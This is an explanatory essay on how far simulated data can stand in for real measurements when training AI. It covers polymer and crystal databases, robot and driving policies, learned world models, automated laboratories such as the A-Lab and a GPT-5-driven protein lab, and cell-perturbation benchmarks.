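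Critics of large materials databases object that the calculations describe conditions that don't exist in a laboratory. DFT searches for new crystals usually assume a perfectly regular structure at absolute zero. In a real crystal, two elements may share the same positions at random. A program that has to assign one element to each position can mistake a known, disordered material for a new, ordered one. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) calls this a persistent problem. Microsoft had used a compound of tantalum and chromium to demonstrate MatterGen, its AI system for designing materials, and Juelsholt argues that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data.

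Temperature matters here because disorder becomes more favourable as a material heats up. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy per mole of those positions by

T × R × ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and R is the gas constant. At 1,000°C this is about 1.8 kcal, more than the limit for chemical accuracy. At absolute zero it is nothing. A calculation that ignores temperature can therefore favour an ordered crystal that would never form in a furnace.

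Yoshida and colleagues reply that this criticism overlooks the purpose of the data. They built PolyOmics to train models, which then learn from measurements how to correct the simulated values, and they don't expect anyone to trust its entry for a single polymer. They take the falling error on real polymers as proof that imperfect simulations are useful.

A network can learn to correct a simulator's errors from a modest number of measurements if the errors are consistent. For example, RadonPy overestimates heat capacity because it ignores quantum effects, but a network can learn the correction if the overestimate is a similar proportion for most polymers. RadonPy finds the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy by cooling the simulated material by 800 degrees in a nanosecond, trillions of times faster than a laboratory would. Predictions of that temperature still improved strongly with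 more simulations, helped by 4,936 measurements.

The reply doesn't help people who search a database for individual new materials, which is the use the critics had in mind. Yoshida and colleagues use PolyOmics this way when they point to polymers in it that seem to exceed a known limit on optical performance. Their claim has some laboratory support, because earlier work with the same software led chemists to make three new polymers that did exceed the limit. PolyOmics also simulates its polymers at room temperature and in a disordered state, so the objection about absolute zero applies to it less than to databases of crystals. But most of its entries leave out crystalline regions and mixtures of polymers, both of which can change how a real plastic behaves.

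High accuracy may not be the best goal for training data. Yoshida (2025), in *Integration of Simulation and the Real World through Sim2Real Machine Learning*, reports that adding random noise to the simulated densities improved predictions of real densities. Perhaps the noise kept the network from learning the simulator's peculiarities too closely. The effect needs more study, because he tested it for only one property and Minami and colleagues had suspected that random variation in the simulations was harmful.

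Yoshida is blunter about the need for measurements: "No experimental data, no transfer." In its next stage, the project therefore plans to add tens of thousands of robot-made measurements a year to the simulated data, according to Yoshida's slides for Japan's science ministry, *高分子材料科学を変革する次世代AI計算基盤* (吉田, 2026).

### Why small networks say little about general AI

The networks in these studies have about 270,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Each network predicts a single property from a fixed list of 190 numbers. The results can't show whether training a language model on simulated polymers would make it better at chemistry in general, let alone at medicine or planning. Even among polymer properties, simulated data helped in only about a quarter of the combinations.

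A larger system might do better by learning all 43 simulated properties together and finding connections that separate small networks miss, or by combining the simulations with what chemists have written. It could also use a richer description of each material. The 190 numbers describe only the repeating unit, so the network gets the same input for two samples of the same plastic, even if one is denser because its maker cooled it more slowly. This missing information may cause some of the error that seems impossible to remove. The fitted values of α and ε are therefore specific to these networks and inputs, and a developer couldn't use them to predict how a general model would improve with more simulation.

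The tests may also undervalue simulation, because they cover only polymers already made and measured. Simulated data might help most with unfamiliar polymers, where a network has no similar measurements to learn from, but Yoshida and colleagues could not check this. On the other hand, the measurements were whatever chemists had happened to publish. A laboratory that chose each polymer to resolve the network's most uncertain predictions could probably learn more from a measurement than the rate of 221 suggests.

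## Robots and driverless cars trained in simulation

Training robots demands more of a simulator than predicting the properties of polymers does. A network that predicts a plastic's density gives a single answer, but each action a robot takes changes what it sees next, so small errors can accumulate until it reaches a situation it never practised. Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a policy. It is usually a neural network that turns camera images and sensor readings into motor commands.

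The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory in Massachusetts, gives the usual reasons for training policies in simulation: simulation produces very large datasets quickly, and the trained policies can reach superhuman skill on some difficult tasks. Simulation is weakest at modelling contact. When a finger touches a cup, the force between them rises from zero to its full value within a fraction of a millimetre, so a small error in the cup's shape or friction can determine whether the simulated cup slips.

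### Practising in many slightly wrong worlds

The standard remedy is to vary the simulated conditions, as described earlier, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Software draws new conditions at the start of each attempt, and the policy π learns to get the highest average reward over all the draws:

maximise E_ξ[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of random values and R is the total reward the policy earns with them. Suppose an engineer doesn't know a cube's friction coefficient but is sure it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. A policy trained across that range either learns a grip that works at any value in it or, if it has a memory, estimates the friction from the cube's first movements and adjusts.

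OpenAI used this method in 2019 for its robot hand. The simulation began with a single fixed value for each quantity, and software widened the ranges whenever the hand did well. After about 13,000 simulated years of practice, the hand finished a real Rubik's cube 60 per cent of the time if the scramble needed 15 turns, and 20 per cent of the time for the hardest scrambles. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network learned only to hold the cube and turn its faces.

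Randomisation can't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out. For example, in *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed small machines to cross gaps and climb steps, and tested them in a simulator based on published data about the parts. Fifteen of the first designs passed in simulation, but none worked when people built them. An agent then used the real trials to add the missing physics to the simulator. With the corrected simulator, 57 of 86 simulated passes also succeeded in reality.

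Searching for good designs makes a simulator's errors matter more, because the designs that score best include those the errors favour. Kokotajlo's imagined program to test a million variations of a rocket in simulation would have the same problem. In *RoboBuilder*, a fairly small number of real trials removed much of the problem, though a third of the designs that passed in simulation still failed in reality. The 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* leaves open whether the work needed to make simulators accurate will limit how much simulated data anyone can produce.

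### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Developers can also train on both kinds of data at once. Russ Tedrake's group at MIT studied this in unusual detail, using a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations. A person steered the real arm for the real ones, and planning software produced the simulated ones. Training reduced a weighted sum of the errors on the two sets:

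L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

With α at 1 the policy learns only from real demonstrations, and with α at 0 only from simulated ones. The group tried several values of α, with 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations, and tested each policy 20 times on the real robot:

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
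| 150 | 20 of 20 | No clear change |

The improvements in the first two rows are too large to put down to luck, even with 20 trials each. Wei and colleagues estimate that doing as well without simulation would have taken several times as many real demonstrations. Success dropped abruptly as the share of real data in the mixture fell to zero, so even a little real data made a big difference.

To test more policies, they replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting, and ran each policy 200 times. Success rose with more simulated data and then levelled off, and only more data from the second simulator, standing in for reality, raised the ceiling. The error in the policy's movements fell roughly as

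error ∝ S^−0.285 × T^−0.587

where S is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and T the number from the stand-in for reality. Doubling S cuts the error by 18 per cent and doubling T cuts it by 33 per cent. With 2,000 of the first and 50 of the second, one more "real" demonstration is worth about 82 simulated ones. That is the same kind of exchange rate as the 221 simulations per measurement for polymers. This formula has no transfer gap, but the error did seem to flatten slightly at the largest values of S.

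Accurate physics mattered more than accurate pictures. Giving the first simulator the same physics as the second made the policy 15.5 per cent better. Making the pictures identical while the physics still differed made it slightly worse, because the pictures no longer showed which simulator's physics applied. Adding a label to identify the simulator recovered the lost performance. When the physics also matched, identical pictures helped.

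Wei and colleagues then looked at how policies trained on both real and simulated data use each kind. When a policy ran on the real robot, most of its movements resembled the real demonstrations, even though its training data included ten times as many simulated ones. It relied on simulated examples in positions that the real ones didn't cover. This would explain why the benefit of adding simulated data levels off once those positions are covered. These results all come from one task with one block, and the group presents the trends, not the exact numbers, as its main result.

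Results from a wider set of tasks look similar. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) describes a simulator, unrelated to DeepMind's Genie, from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Over eight tasks, policies trained on 500 to 1,500 simulated demonstrations averaged 0.83 on real robots, against 0.75 for policies trained on 500 real demonstrations. When both kinds of policy were trained on 500 demonstrations, those trained on real data scored higher. Each simulated demonstration was therefore less useful than a real one, but a developer who can cheaply make three times as many may still get better results.

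Simulators can also help test policies trained on real data. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average difference of 0.04. A team could use such a simulator to discard weak policies before testing on a real robot. The agreement is less certain to hold if developers train policies to score well in the simulator, because the policies might then learn its errors, as the machines in *RoboBuilder* did.

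### New driving scenes from old recordings

People rarely get into trouble when driving, so a policy trained only on recordings of good drivers has few examples to learn from of how to recover after drifting towards the kerb. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) made the missing examples by altering about 100,000 real driving scenes.

The researchers first rebuild each scene in three dimensions using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints. They then move the car off its recorded path, by up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways. A second program works out a safe way to continue from there, while simulated traffic reacts to the car. Finally, the software draws what the car's cameras would have seen and discards scenes with collisions, broken traffic rules or poor images.

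Tian and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the safe continuation. The first finds a human manoeuvre that brings the car back to where the real driver ended up. The second uses a rule-based planner that is given the exact position of every vehicle, and explores a wider range of solutions. They generated 147,000 scenes with the first method and 237,000 with the second, then trained several driving policies on real and simulated scenes together.

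The tests give each plan a score out of 100:

score = (product of penalties) × (weighted average of progress, comfort and other measures)

A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however smooth it is, because its penalty factor is zero. The navtest benchmark contains 12,146 varied real scenes, and navhard concentrates on difficult ones.

| Driving policy | navhard, without and with simulation | navtest, without and with simulation |
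|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller version | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger version | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

The largest gains were 8.6 points on navhard and 2.9 on navtest, where human drivers score 90.3.

Some policies kept improving as simulated data was added to a fixed amount of real data. DiffusionDrive improved by a roughly constant amount each time the total data grew by a given factor. LTF stopped improving once there was as much simulated data as real, and then got worse. This is probably because LTF can give only one answer, so when some examples pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average goes straight into it. DiffusionDrive can represent both choices. The largest simulated set brought the total to only about 3.4 times the real data, so nobody knows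 whether DiffusionDrive would keep improving up to ten or a hundred times the real data.

The quality of the simulation mattered as well as the amount. Training on 141,000 scenes in which traffic ignored the car gave worse results than training on 120,000 in which traffic reacted to it. Scenes in which the car steered back to the human driver's path stopped helping sooner than more exploratory ones. Simulation still helped as the real data grew from 10,000 scenes to 100,000, which suggests that driving is still far from the point the block-pushing robot reached with 150 demonstrations.

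The navhard gains probably overstate the effect on real roads. The second of the benchmark's two stages consists of 4,164 scenes rendered with Gaussian splatting, the same technique that produced the training data, so a policy could gain points there partly by getting used to such images. DiffusionDrive improved by 6.3 points in that stage but by only 0.8 in the first, which uses real images. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smaller GTRS-Dense gained 7.6 points in the second stage and 5.3 in the first. The navtest gains are a better guide, but both benchmarks calculate what would have happened if the car had followed the plan, and Tian and colleagues didn't test the policies in a real car.

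### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has driven real cars for long enough to give stronger evidence. It was one of Timothy B. Lee's main examples when he doubted that simulation could produce superhuman ability. Waymo had driven a thousand times as far in simulation as on roads, and the simulated distance equalled about 25,000 human driving lifetimes, by the calculation in Understanding AI. Yet its cars still had trouble with unusual traffic and police officers' directions, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. Lee's explanation was that simulating an officer properly would mean simulating the officer's brain.

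Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles without a human driver by February 2026. It gave the simulated distance only as "billions" of miles, so the current ratio of simulated to real miles is unknown. The company opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

Waymo's safety record is good. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company has an interest in the result, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and used crash reports that regulators require. The study is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in America, so even 200 million miles would produce only two or three deaths at the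 average human rate, too few for a firm comparison.

Lee was therefore too pessimistic about freeways, and the cars now look clearly safer than human drivers, judging by injuries. But he was right that unusual situations would remain hard. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

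None of this shows how much of the improvement came from simulation. Waymo's real mileage grew tenfold over the same years, its sensors and software improved, and nobody outside the company can compare its cars with ones trained on less simulated driving. The record is consistent with Lee's claim that real driving is what makes the simulator good.

### Simulators that learn from video

Waymo's newest simulator is a world model, the kind of learned simulator that Silver and Sutton want agents to use. It predicts each new image from the earlier ones and the action taken:

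P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a_t)

where x_t is the image at time t and a_t is the action, such as turning the wheel. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move around in, and Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of models that robot and car makers can adapt. Both learned from huge collections of video. Nvidia says it drew on 20 million hours for Cosmos.

Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) as well as camera images. A reconstruction like those in SimScale breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded what was there. A learned model fills in what is missing. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, or replay a real trip to see whether the car could safely have been less cautious. They can also simulate events that Waymo's fleet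 has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Waymo's simulator can show things its cars have never seen, such as elephants and tornadoes, because other people's cameras recorded something similar. The method still depends on observational data, but it lets Waymo use experience collected elsewhere. This is valuable because no company could stage events like tornadoes often enough to collect the data itself.

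A convincing video can still get the physics wrong. For their Physics-IQ test, published in 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as falling and colliding objects, gave video models the start of each film, and compared the models' continuations with what had happened. A score of 100 meant that a model's video matched the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The best model scored below 30, and the most realistic-looking videos were not the most accurate. Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulations of balls. The models predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly, but failed at speeds outside the training range and tended to imitate the closest training example.

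Both studies predate Genie 3, and newer models may do better. But when DeepMind released Genie 3, it said the model had trouble simulating several independent agents in one scene, as a busy junction requires, and could keep a world going for only a few minutes. Waymo also acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. Its announcement includes many examples but no figures on how often the simulated events match real ones.

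How much this matters depends on the task. To learn that an elephant is an obstacle, a car mostly needs realistic pictures. Braking on snow is different. A car's stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, it needs about 14 metres if μ is 0.7 and 49 metres if μ is 0.2, and two snowy streets that look the same on video can differ by that much. Developers can get round this by calculating the car's own motion with an ordinary physics program and using the learned model only for the surroundings, but they still have to measure the friction.

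### Whether stronger models gain less from simulation

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, thinks that substitutes for real robot data will become less useful as models improve. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that simulation, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers each help only where they overlap with what the real robot should do. A weak model might fail to distinguish a simulated kitchen from a real one, and so apply what it learned in simulation to the real kitchen. A stronger model can distinguish them and learns separate behaviour for each, so the useful overlap shrinks. Developers could hide the differences, but that would also hide information the model needs.

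He still accepts substitutes such as simulation as a supplement to real data. In Patel's interview with him, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he said that a pilot learns well from a flight simulator because the pilot's aim is to fly the real plane, whereas a model is simply trained to master every dataset it gets. He expects models with a strong grounding in real data to make better use of simulation, as language models did with synthetic text. But he also says that a system can use experience it generates itself to rehearse skills and compare possible actions, but that this experience adds no new information about the world, which is close to an informal statement of the data processing inequality.

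Wei and colleagues' experiments support part of the essay's argument. Their best policies learned to tell simulation from reality. Just before a policy chose a movement, a simple test of its internal signals could identify whether it was in simulation or the real world 74 to 93 per cent of the time. Hiding the visual difference between the two harmed the policies' performance, as Levine would expect. But the same policies gained a great deal from simulated data, so a model can recognise a simulation and still learn from it.

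Stronger evidence against the essay comes from Levine's own company. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues filmed people doing household jobs and added the films to a robot model's training. The films helped only if the model had already learned from a wide variety of real robot data. With that preparation, adding the films raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32 to 71 per cent, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57 to 78 per cent. As the earlier robot data became more varied, the model's internal representations of human and robot movements grew more alike. They should have grown less alike if stronger models always separated substitute data from real data.

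This result comes from human video, which at least shows real physics, and it may not hold for simulation. Kareer and colleagues also varied the data used to train the model, but not the model's size. Still, the result fits what Levine told Patel better than it fits *Sporks of AGI*. The successes in *Genie Sim 3.0* also fit what Levine said, because the policies that trained "only" on simulated demonstrations started from π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that had already learned from real robots.

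The usual reply to Levine is that simulators are improving too. One reader of Levine's essay argued that they could improve faster than models learn to detect them, given how realistic generated images have become. But Wei and colleagues found that more realistic images reliably help only when the physics is right, and learned simulators are weakest at physics. The reader also proposed testing the question directly by training models on more and more synthetic data to see whether their performance falls. Repeating that test with models of very different sizes would settle much of the argument, but none of these studies did so.

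The evidence so far supports using simulated data to supplement real data. Adding it can help as much as collecting several times the real data a team already has, especially when the team has little. The evidence doesn't show that stronger models gain less from simulated data, or that any amount of it can replace real data.

Real data is expensive, though. In *The One Nine Thesis*, the commentator Rintamaki puts the price of good robot demonstrations at $40 to $60 an hour and calls a company that relies on buying them unsustainable. At $50 an hour, a million hours would cost $50 million, which a large AI company could afford, and a hundred million hours would cost $5 billion, which few could. Levine's answer is to put robots to work and let them learn on the job, a proposal he repeated on the podcast Automated in 2026. Waymo's passengers already pay for its cars to practice this way, but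 the company spent more than a decade making the cars good enough to carry passengers.

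## How fast automated laboratories can produce data

Robots can work more easily in laboratories than in homes because engineers can arrange the room around them and put every sample in the same kind of container. They can also run all night. How much data they produce depends on how long each experiment takes, how many fit in the room at once, and how quickly software can use the results to choose the next experiments.

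### A laboratory that picks its own recipes

The A-Lab at Berkeley Lab in California makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. It cost $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab works. It starts with a target compound that DFT calculations predict to be stable. A program trained on published papers proposes up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second program picks the temperature. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders, heat them for four hours, let them cool, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine.

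Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software compares the powder's pattern with those of known and predicted crystals and estimates how much of the powder is the target. If the target makes up half of the powder or less, another program proposes a new recipe.

This last program assumes that powders react two at a time and records what each pair produces. If a new recipe would lead to a mixture the laboratory has already produced, the program can predict the remaining reactions and skip the test, which removes up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes. It also avoids intermediate compounds that would release little energy by turning into the target, because they tend to react slowly. One calcium iron phosphate first formed through intermediates with only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom left to release. A recipe whose intermediate had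 77 thousandths left increased the yield by about 70 per cent.

Over 17 days, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets. It tested about 21 recipes a day, roughly a tenth of the capacity of 200 samples a day that Popular Science reported. Only 30 per cent of the recipes worked. Thirty of the 36 successes came from the first program's recipes, so the laboratory relied mostly on published chemistry. Learning from its own results improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had no yield at first.

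Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. When the researchers reground some of the failed powders by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

### What the X-rays showed

The 2023 paper originally claimed 41 new compounds. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked these and two more that the original team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known compounds with the random disorder that Juelsholt warns about.

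X-rays scatter off electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons are hard to tell apart in an X-ray pattern. A pattern can therefore fit both the predicted, ordered crystal and a known, disordered one. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists must rule out known materials before claiming a new one, and that automated analysis of X-ray patterns isn't yet reliable enough to do this.

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes, and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, which explains much of the remaining difference between the two groups.

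Both sides accept that the robots mixed, heated and measured the powders without help, but they disagreed about how to interpret the results. For training data, it matters little whether a compound is new, and the nearly 250 failed recipes are useful too. Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because if the software regularly labels disordered powders as ordered, a model trained on its output will learn the same error. Such errors also affect which experiments the laboratory runs, because the search stops once the software reports a success.

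### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

Robots can handle many more liquid samples than powder samples. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and asked the model to lower the cost of making protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria make a protein from added DNA. The mixture also contains salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients, and small changes in any of them can affect the yield.

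*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes experiments that GPT-5 designed for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times, alongside standards and controls. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then filled the wells, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch.

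In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on about 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The six rounds that GPT-5 designed used 480 of the plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result is for one protein in one system, and that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

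It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. A litre of the earlier mixture cost $1,676 and yielded about 2.4 grams, while a litre of the new one cost about $1,280 and yielded 3.04 grams. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield therefore contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram. More than four fifths of the reduction in cost per litre came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, but those amounts seem to have come from the laboratory's standard procedure rather than from GPT-5.

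The higher yield has several possible causes. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The preprint also reports no comparison between GPT-5 and a simpler program choosing mixtures for the same robots.

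Six rounds of 20-hour reactions add up to only five days, but the project took six months. People had to buy new ingredients, fix solutions that formed solids and clogged the dispensing equipment, and prepare better extract. The last three rounds took two months, so the work was already getting faster. A better-organised laboratory could probably save a lot more time without speeding up the reactions.

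Yields in the plates were also an imperfect guide to yields in other containers. Mixtures get less oxygen in the small wells than in larger tubes. The record mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes that staff filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates. Another yielded 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in the plates. A cheap, fast experiment can therefore have a fidelity problem too, because it stands in for the larger process that people want to improve.

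### Many readings from one reaction

A laboratory can also get more data from each experiment. At North Carolina State University, Milad Abolhasani's group makes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, by pumping chemicals through a narrow heated tube. Earlier systems of this kind kept conditions constant until the reaction finished, which could take an hour, and then took a reading. The group's new system changes conditions continuously and can take a reading every half second, according to NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025).

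Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, explains the method. The pumps gradually slow down, so the time τ that the liquid is due to spend in the tube increases steadily:

τ = τ₀ + αt

where τ₀ is the starting value, usually one minute, t is the time since the slowdown began, and α is 0.6. A second formula works out how long the liquid in each reading really spent inside. It works only if neighbouring portions of liquid stay separate, so the group coiled and bent the tube in a way that limits mixing along its length. The results matched those of ordinary experiments to within 1 per cent.

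Fifteen experiments give 15 data points with the old method and at least 720 with the new one, if the instruments take a reading every ten seconds. But the 720 points share only 15 settings of the other five variables (two temperatures and three mixing ratios). They are more informative than 15 separate experiments but much less informative than 720. NC State claims only that the method produces at least ten times more data.

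Alsaiari's group trained a model on the data and used it to make crystals in four target colours, from green to orange. The first attempt produced the right colour each time, although getting the purest colour took up to ten attempts. The group could go from the first samples to continuous production within a day.

This approach suits reactions that take minutes in a clear liquid and change its colour. It would be much harder to use in the A-Lab, where robots must cool and grind each powder before measuring it.

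### Laboratories with bigger plans

Several newer laboratories have announced much larger goals. Google DeepMind said its British laboratory would make and test hundreds of materials a day, but the A-Lab's first run reached only a tenth of its stated capacity, so DeepMind's actual rate may also be lower than announced. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025. Its co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk co-wrote the A-Lab paper, so the company should know how difficult automated X-ray analysis can be.

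Lila Sciences said in 2025 that its system had taken four months to find new catalysts for producing hydrogen. Outsiders would need to know how many candidates the system tested and how the catalysts performed in an independent laboratory before they could compare this with the results from Berkeley or Boston.

The American government's Genesis Mission is the broadest of these plans. President Trump's order of November 2025 told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform for AI systems. The department had 240 days to review which robotic laboratories it could use, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Some of the benefit could come from the decades of experimental results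 that the national laboratories already hold but nobody has prepared for training AI.

### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows what a good experimental dataset can do. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 140,000 by April 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold's training data.

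For most of these structures, researchers had to purify a protein, persuade it to form crystals, and work out the positions of its atoms from the way the crystals scattered X-rays. The archive's American managers estimate that redoing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing AlphaFold's training data would cost around

140,000 × $100,000 = $14 billion

The computing was cheap by comparison. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. Almost all the biologists who collected the structures did so to understand particular proteins, not to train AI, and journals required them to deposit their results.

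AlphaFold also used observational data, including billions of protein sequences from many species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related sequences gives clues to the shape. DeepMind also generated data by having an early version predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins. It discarded the low-confidence parts and trained the final version on a mixture of predictions and real structures. This improved accuracy, but the early version's predictions were useful only because it had been trained on real structures.

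Robots could now do some of this work much faster. A modern X-ray source can record the data from a crystal in minutes. But growing the crystal can take days or months, and some proteins never form one.

Protein structures also make unusually good training data. Many proteins fold into much the same shape in any laboratory, whereas living cells are less consistent. Each experiment gives the positions of thousands of atoms, and other researchers can check the result.

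### A hundred million cells

Biologists now collect large amounts of data on how cells respond to perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. In a common method called Perturb-seq, a virus delivers a molecular tool that turns one gene up or down in each cell, along with a tag that identifies the gene. About a week later, a sequencing machine reads the tag and the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Cells with different changes can share a dish, so a laboratory can run thousands of these experiments at once.

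The datasets have grown quickly. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, published in 2023, used two screens that covered 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations, each with more than 170,000 cells. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, has 100 million cells. But these come from about 1,100 drug treatments on 50 cancer cell lines, or about 55,000 combinations with around 1,800 cells each. Extra cells make the average for each combination more precise but add no data on untested drugs.

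Many researchers expected large neural networks to learn general rules from data like these. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven, including five foundation models that had first trained on records of huge numbers of cells. For changes to two genes at once, they compared the networks with a very simple prediction:

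change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and changing gene B raises it by 3, the formula predicts that changing both will raise it by 5. It can't predict any interaction between A and B, yet none of the networks beat it. The networks also didn't consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effect of changing a single gene that was not changed in their training data.

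In the same study, a simple linear model improved little with ordinary cell records and more with data from perturbation experiments on another type of cell. This fits the earlier argument that deliberately changing a system can provide information that observation leaves out. The networks' poor results are therefore weak evidence against collecting perturbation data.

*Systema* helps explain why simple methods do so well. It found that plain averages over the perturbed cells did about as well as three deep-learning methods across ten datasets. Perturbed cells often respond in similar ways whichever gene has changed, for instance by growing more slowly, so the average captures much of the response. The GEARS paper had used weaker comparisons, including a baseline that predicted no change.

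Defenders of the networks reply that the usual measure of error is misleading. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by making cautious predictions and missing the few genes that matter. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes a network that captured the main direction of each response and distinguished the perturbations well, but had a larger overall error than the average. A biologist looking for drug targets might still prefer the network. In one *VCBench* (2026) test, the models' squared error was about 10 per cent lower than in an easier test, but they identified 23 per cent fewer of the 50 most affected genes.

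Newer results are mixed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a network that beat several simple methods, and *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports another that matched or beat strong competitors, though a linear model stayed close on average error. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) points to a test of the reverse problem, working out which perturbation caused a given response, in which three models built to predict responses did little better than chance.

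No model was best on every dataset in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026). Two models that identified the responding genes well on two older screens used gene descriptions derived from language models, so some of their skill came from what biologists had already written. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models help.

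Measuring more cells of the same kind probably won't settle the question. A cell's response depends on its type, the dose and the time since the change, and sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after the change. There are also too many combinations to test. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and the screen that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used for their two-gene test covered 124 pairs.

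### What robots can't hurry

Automation speeds up handling, measuring and choosing experiments. It has little effect on how long the material or organism takes to respond, and that varies enormously:

| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Reading the colour of a liquid in a flow reactor | Half a second |
| Heating a powder in the A-Lab | 4 hours, plus cooling |
| Making a batch of cell-free protein | 6 to 20 hours |
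| One division of a common human cell line | About a day |
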